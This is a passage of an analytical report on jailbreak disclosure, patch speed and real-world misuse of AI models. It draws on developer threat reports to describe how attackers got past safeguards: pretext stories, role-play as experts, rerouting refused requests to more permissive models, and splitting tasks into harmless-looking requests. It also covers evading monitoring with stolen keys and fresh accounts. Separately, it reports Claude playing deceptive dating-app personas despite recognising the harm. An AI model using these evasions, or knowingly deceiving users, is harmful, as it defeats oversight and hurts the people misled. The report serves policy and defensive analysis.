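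| Universal jailbreak of a SpaceXAI model | October 2025 | Automated reply | n/a | None known |
| Amazon's technique, Fable 5 | June 11, 2026, to officials | Government lifts the controls on June 30, 2026 | 19 | By June 30 |

The 90 and 50 days are how long the finders or coordinators waited before publishing. A company might have patched the attack on the second day or not at all.

Even the 19 days for Fable 5 are approximate. Amazon may have told Anthropic before or after it told officials, and Anthropic may have finished the classifier some days before the government approved it. Anthropic also had far more reason to hurry than it would after an ordinary report, because it couldn't sell its newest model until it had satisfied the government. But government testing may have slowed the patch. We can't tell from this case whether a typical patch takes two days or two months.

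Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks immediately after it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise includes no deadline for confirming severity or for a complete fix.

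## Which attacks are used in practice and which never enter the public record

A patch does the most good when it blocks a method attackers would otherwise have used. The main evidence on which methods attackers use comes from reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish about people they have caught misusing their models.

### From copied prompts to plausible stories

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how known government-backed hackers and propagandists used the company's Gemini chatbot. The hacking groups came from more than 20 countries. In a handful of cases, attackers copied a jailbreak prompt they had found online and added a request of their own, such as basic instructions to create ransomware. Google says these attempts failed. One group used a public jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic, got a refusal and gave up. Other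 attackers reworded a request or sent it several times, without success.

These failures are weak evidence that published jailbreaks are harmless. The people involved made few attempts, put in little effort and tried only one chatbot. Google's example of a public prompt links to an online collection by the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, which Google could read as easily as any attacker. Google may have already blocked such prompts, or Gemini may have refused because the requests were so blatant.

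Later that year, attackers had more success with simple lies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and Gemini gave useful answers. The hacker later used the same story for other tasks, including phishing. An Iranian group claimed to be students finishing a university project or writing a paper.

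Google responded by strengthening its classifiers and the model, but noted that the same questions would be harmless coming from a real contestant. A patch against this kind of lie can inconvenience honest users, much as the Fable 5 patch did.

Attackers' cover stories became more professional in 2026. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher while looking for weaknesses in specific American targets. The May edition described hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security expert. Such prompts were the only example Google gave under "LLM Jailbreak" in its list of attackers' techniques. Google also said that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core security of frontier models.

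Asking a model to play an expert closely resembles the role-play prompts that people shared in 2022. Similar ideas appear in *Public Disclosures*, the 0DIN bounty programme's public list, where one entry involves impersonating an authority figure and another presents the request as an educational research document. Attackers can therefore use the same attack families as published jailbreaks without copying any prompt, so a test set is more useful if it covers many wordings of each family.

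Some attackers also have the resources to search for jailbreaks themselves, so they don't have to wait for someone to publish one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts by other AI labs to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

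Attackers do use other public material heavily. Anthropic found several groups running publicly available AI hacking frameworks or adaptations of them, and Google found hackers using tools from the code-sharing site GitHub to pool accounts at several AI companies. For these groups, public software may matter more than public jailbreak prompts.

### Going to another model

An attacker who gets a refusal can also try a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported in October 2025 that attackers increasingly appeared to use several models, and in 2026 that they may use different ones at different stages of an operation.

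In one case Anthropic describes, its biology classifier blocked a request in May 2026 involving a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. A later version sent biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and the developer wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude.

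The classifier worked, but the researchers could still get help elsewhere. A test of one model can't measure that risk, because an attacker needs only one capable model to answer. Strong safeguards on one model still help if the other models available are much less capable. In another case, a researcher planning risky work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with older or smaller Claude models, because the classifiers on Anthropic's best models blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given only limited help.

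In September 2026, Google found that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026). In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from basic prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Copied jailbreaks could become a smaller part of misuse as a result, although an agent may still need a jailbreak for some steps.

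### What developers can't see or don't report

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and clumsy attacks are probably easier to detect. Suppose attackers make 500 attempts with copied jailbreaks and 500 with plausible stories. If a developer detects half of the copied jailbreaks but only one in twenty of the stories, it finds 250 copied jailbreaks and 25 stories. Copied jailbreaks would then seem to account for 91% of attempts, when the true share was half.

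Anthropic says the cases it describes were the most notable and novel activity it had found, so they aren't typical. It would be unlikely to include an attacker who pasted in an old jailbreak and failed. The apparent shift from copied prompts to plausible stories may therefore be partly a change in what companies chose to describe.

Attackers can also hide their activity from the developer. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign with stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a company's model. This traffic would have looked to Anthropic like it came from the keys' owners. The platform for life scientists used a service that kept no data, which hid the content of its requests.

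Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because an attacker can run one privately. Google found that a Russian government-backed group had used malware that prompted Qwen, an open Chinese model, for commands to steal documents. The malware reached Qwen through an online service, so there was some outside traffic to observe. If the group had run the model on its own computers, neither Qwen's developer nor the service would have seen the requests.

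Companies also have an interest in reporting that their safeguards worked. Google and Anthropic describe failures too, which makes their accounts more credible. One favourable result in Anthropic's report is that, apart from one case of copying Claude's abilities, none of its misuse cases involved Claude Fable 5 or Mythos, a related model with more restricted access. However, the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months.

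A random sample would reflect typical misuse better than a selection of striking cases. A company could randomly select 1,000 cases of detected misuse and count how many involved a published jailbreak, a new wording of a known type or no jailbreak at all. In a related exercise in biology, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even within that group, the striking cases would have been a misleading guide to typical use.

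### How many attacks are hidden

In August 2026, 0DIN listed 92 public submissions and 767 hidden ones. The public share was therefore

$$\frac{92}{92 + 767} \approx 10.7\%$$

Some of the hidden submissions may have been waiting for publication. One jailbreak that reached 0DIN in July 2025 became public 265 days later. If 0DIN received submissions at a steady rate and published each one after 265 days, at least 35% should have been public by late August 2026, because the programme had been running for at least 405 days. The actual share was less than a third of that. Submissions may have increased recently, most may wait longer than 265 days, or 0DIN may never publish some of them.

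The 11% figure describes one bounty programme, 0DIN, and can't meaningfully be applied to attacks found elsewhere. 0DIN sells customers access to reports hundreds of days before publication, so it would have less to sell if it published everything at once. A programme with permanent NDAs might publish almost nothing, academics eventually publish much of what they find, and criminals have little reason to publish anything.

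0DIN's 767 hidden submissions may contain fewer than 767 new weaknesses, because several may use the same attack family and some may resemble public attacks. All ten entries displayed on 0DIN's page had a low severity rating. If 0DIN tends to publish milder attacks first, the public entries would be a poor guide to the hidden ones.

Two programmes could estimate the wider total by comparing their collections, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If the first programme has $n_1$ attack families, the second has $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

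$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If participants in one programme found 200 families of attacks, those in the other found 150, and 30 were common to both (invented figures), the estimated total would be 1,000. Together they would have found 320, leaving about 680 that neither group had seen. The method assumes that the two groups search independently, but both would probably find the easiest attacks, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out attacks that bounty hunters are unlikely to look for or report.

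### Who can test an unpublished attack

Whether secrecy weakens testing depends on who has the attack.

| Reason it stays unpublished | Who can still test models against it |
|---|---|
| Bounty contract | The company that received it, and any others it tells |
| Government testing | The government institute and the developer it informs |
| Commercial value | The seller, its customers and developers that receive the report |
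| Criminal use | The criminals, and a developer that catches them |
| Danger | The finder and anyone the finder trusts with it |
| Too long or unoriginal for a paper | The researcher, and often nobody else |

Government institutes may be in the best position to test a secret attack on several companies' models. Davies says that UK AISI works with most of the leading developers and that it found, reported and helped fix attacks on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. If its agreements allow, the institute could take an attack it found in one company's model and try it on another's without publishing anything.

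Commercial secrecy makes access to attack reports depend on the ability to pay. 0DIN says its customers see the same reports that developers use to patch their systems. A bank with a subscription could therefore test its chatbot against an undisclosed attack, while a university without one would have to wait for public disclosure.

Criminals have the strongest reason to keep a working jailbreak away from developers, because a patch could ruin their product. Google investigated Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It actually ran on several outside products, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts it identified. A developer that catches such a service can add the prompts in its logs to its tests, but other developers can use them only if it shares them.

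When an attack is dangerous, its finder has good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from everyone who could fix it. A finder who refuses to publish, as Pliny did in July 2026, can still tell a trusted coordinator.

Attacks that are too dull to publish may be the most likely to be lost. Pretending to be a student is an old trick that would make a poor research paper, yet Google caught real attackers using it. Long conversations that wear down a model's safeguards are also awkward to publish and replay, because the model may answer differently the next time. Many of these cases need little secrecy, and a public archive that accepted unoriginal results would preserve them.

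### Which kinds of attack get too little attention

A few striking examples can't show that an area of jailbreak research is neglected, meaning that it gets little work relative to its importance. This applies even to areas that seem easy to overlook, such as long conversations, less-used languages, requests split into harmless parts and slow misuse across many accounts.

Five of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry use more than one turn, and none in the MLCommons benchmark do. People have beaten several defences with multi-turn attacks, so it is fair to say that these two collections neglect them. But the counts don't show that researchers neglect them, because both collections' admission rules leave out many published attacks.

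Splitting a harmful project into harmless requests is common in the cases that developers describe. Google found malware that prompted Gemini for ordinary-looking pieces of code, then used them to download and run other malicious software. Google thought the prompts were unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know their purpose. Anthropic describes someone who used Claude to help buy goods for Russian government and defence customers in ways that evaded European trade controls, through requests for prices and suppliers that each looked mundane.

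In another, much larger deception among Anthropic's cases, a Chinese company used Claude to run the profiles on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 fake profiles. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the company made money from the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but still replied in character.

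Under a strict definition, many of these cases aren't jailbreaks, since the model gives answers that its safeguards allow. Standard jailbreak tests begin with a harmful request and check whether the model answers it. They can't easily include a series of requests that are each harmless on their own, even if attackers use that method often. Researchers may be studying the problem under another name, such as fraud detection or account monitoring, and a count of jailbreak papers alone would miss that work.

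Outsiders also have difficulty testing misuse across many accounts. A researcher with one account can test whether a model refuses a request, but only the developer can see whether thousands of accounts belong to the same operation. Anthropic attributes one campaign to copy Claude's reasoning to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the campaign moved to another. Bans also failed to keep out the operator of the life-science platform, who regained access within days.

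The case for more work on less-used languages is weaker. Google caught attackers using more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. They apparently wanted to copy Gemini's abilities in languages other than English, which is different from using a rare language to disguise a harmful request. Translation attacks also did badly in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues once a judge checked whether the answers were useful. If that result holds more widely, a small number of tests in less-used languages might be about right.

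### Which harms get the most protection

Davies measures a model's resistance by how long UK AISI's team takes to find a universal jailbreak. The measure is rough because the time depends on the team's skill and the attacks it already knows, but it shows large differences.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for a narrow set of biological ones | 30 times |
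| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 times |
| Models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | More than 40 times |

These are examples from a talk, so the ratios aren't averages. They still explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post successful jailbreaks of the same model online. The company may have tested biological requests, and the posted jailbreaks may involve requests it guards against much less.

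Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate work by developers, such as adding classifiers or training models to resist attacks. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and scores on a difficult science test explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. Developers can't rely on greater capability to make models robust, so what they choose to work on matters a great deal.

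People who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can alter them and remove its safeguards. Davies reports much less progress in safeguarding these models. A developer can put a classifier in front of a model it runs itself, but can't make people who download a model keep one.

Severity explains much of the difference in protection between types of harm. A biological weapon could kill very large numbers of people, so it makes sense to protect against it before other misuse. Anthropic also gave its recent models stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that they could give dangerous help. Developers have based protection more on possible harm than on harm they can already observe. For example, Claude almost never refused the conversations that the dating apps used to deceive thousands of real people.

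Ease of scoring doesn't explain the broad pattern well. Experts have to judge whether biological instructions would work, while almost anyone can recognise a toxic remark. If developers mostly guarded against what was easy to score, we'd expect stronger safeguards against toxic remarks than against biological instructions, but Davies found the opposite.

But the difficulty of recognising harm does affect protection within biology. Anthropic's classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons. In two cases involving toxins and venoms, it let most of the work through by design, because the same methods can produce painkillers or poisons. A better classifier alone wouldn't solve this problem, since the same request can come from someone developing a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it would need to check who its users are and offer the most advanced biological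 abilities only to trusted ones.

Outside pressure is harder to separate from severity, since governments and journalists also pay most attention to catastrophic risks. The government kept Fable 5 offline, and that pressure clearly influenced the speed of the patch. Differences between companies are also hard to explain by severity alone, because a biological weapon would be just as deadly whichever model helped make it. A company whose model takes 30 minutes to break may have less money for safeguards, face less pressure to improve them or consider its model less capable of serious harm.
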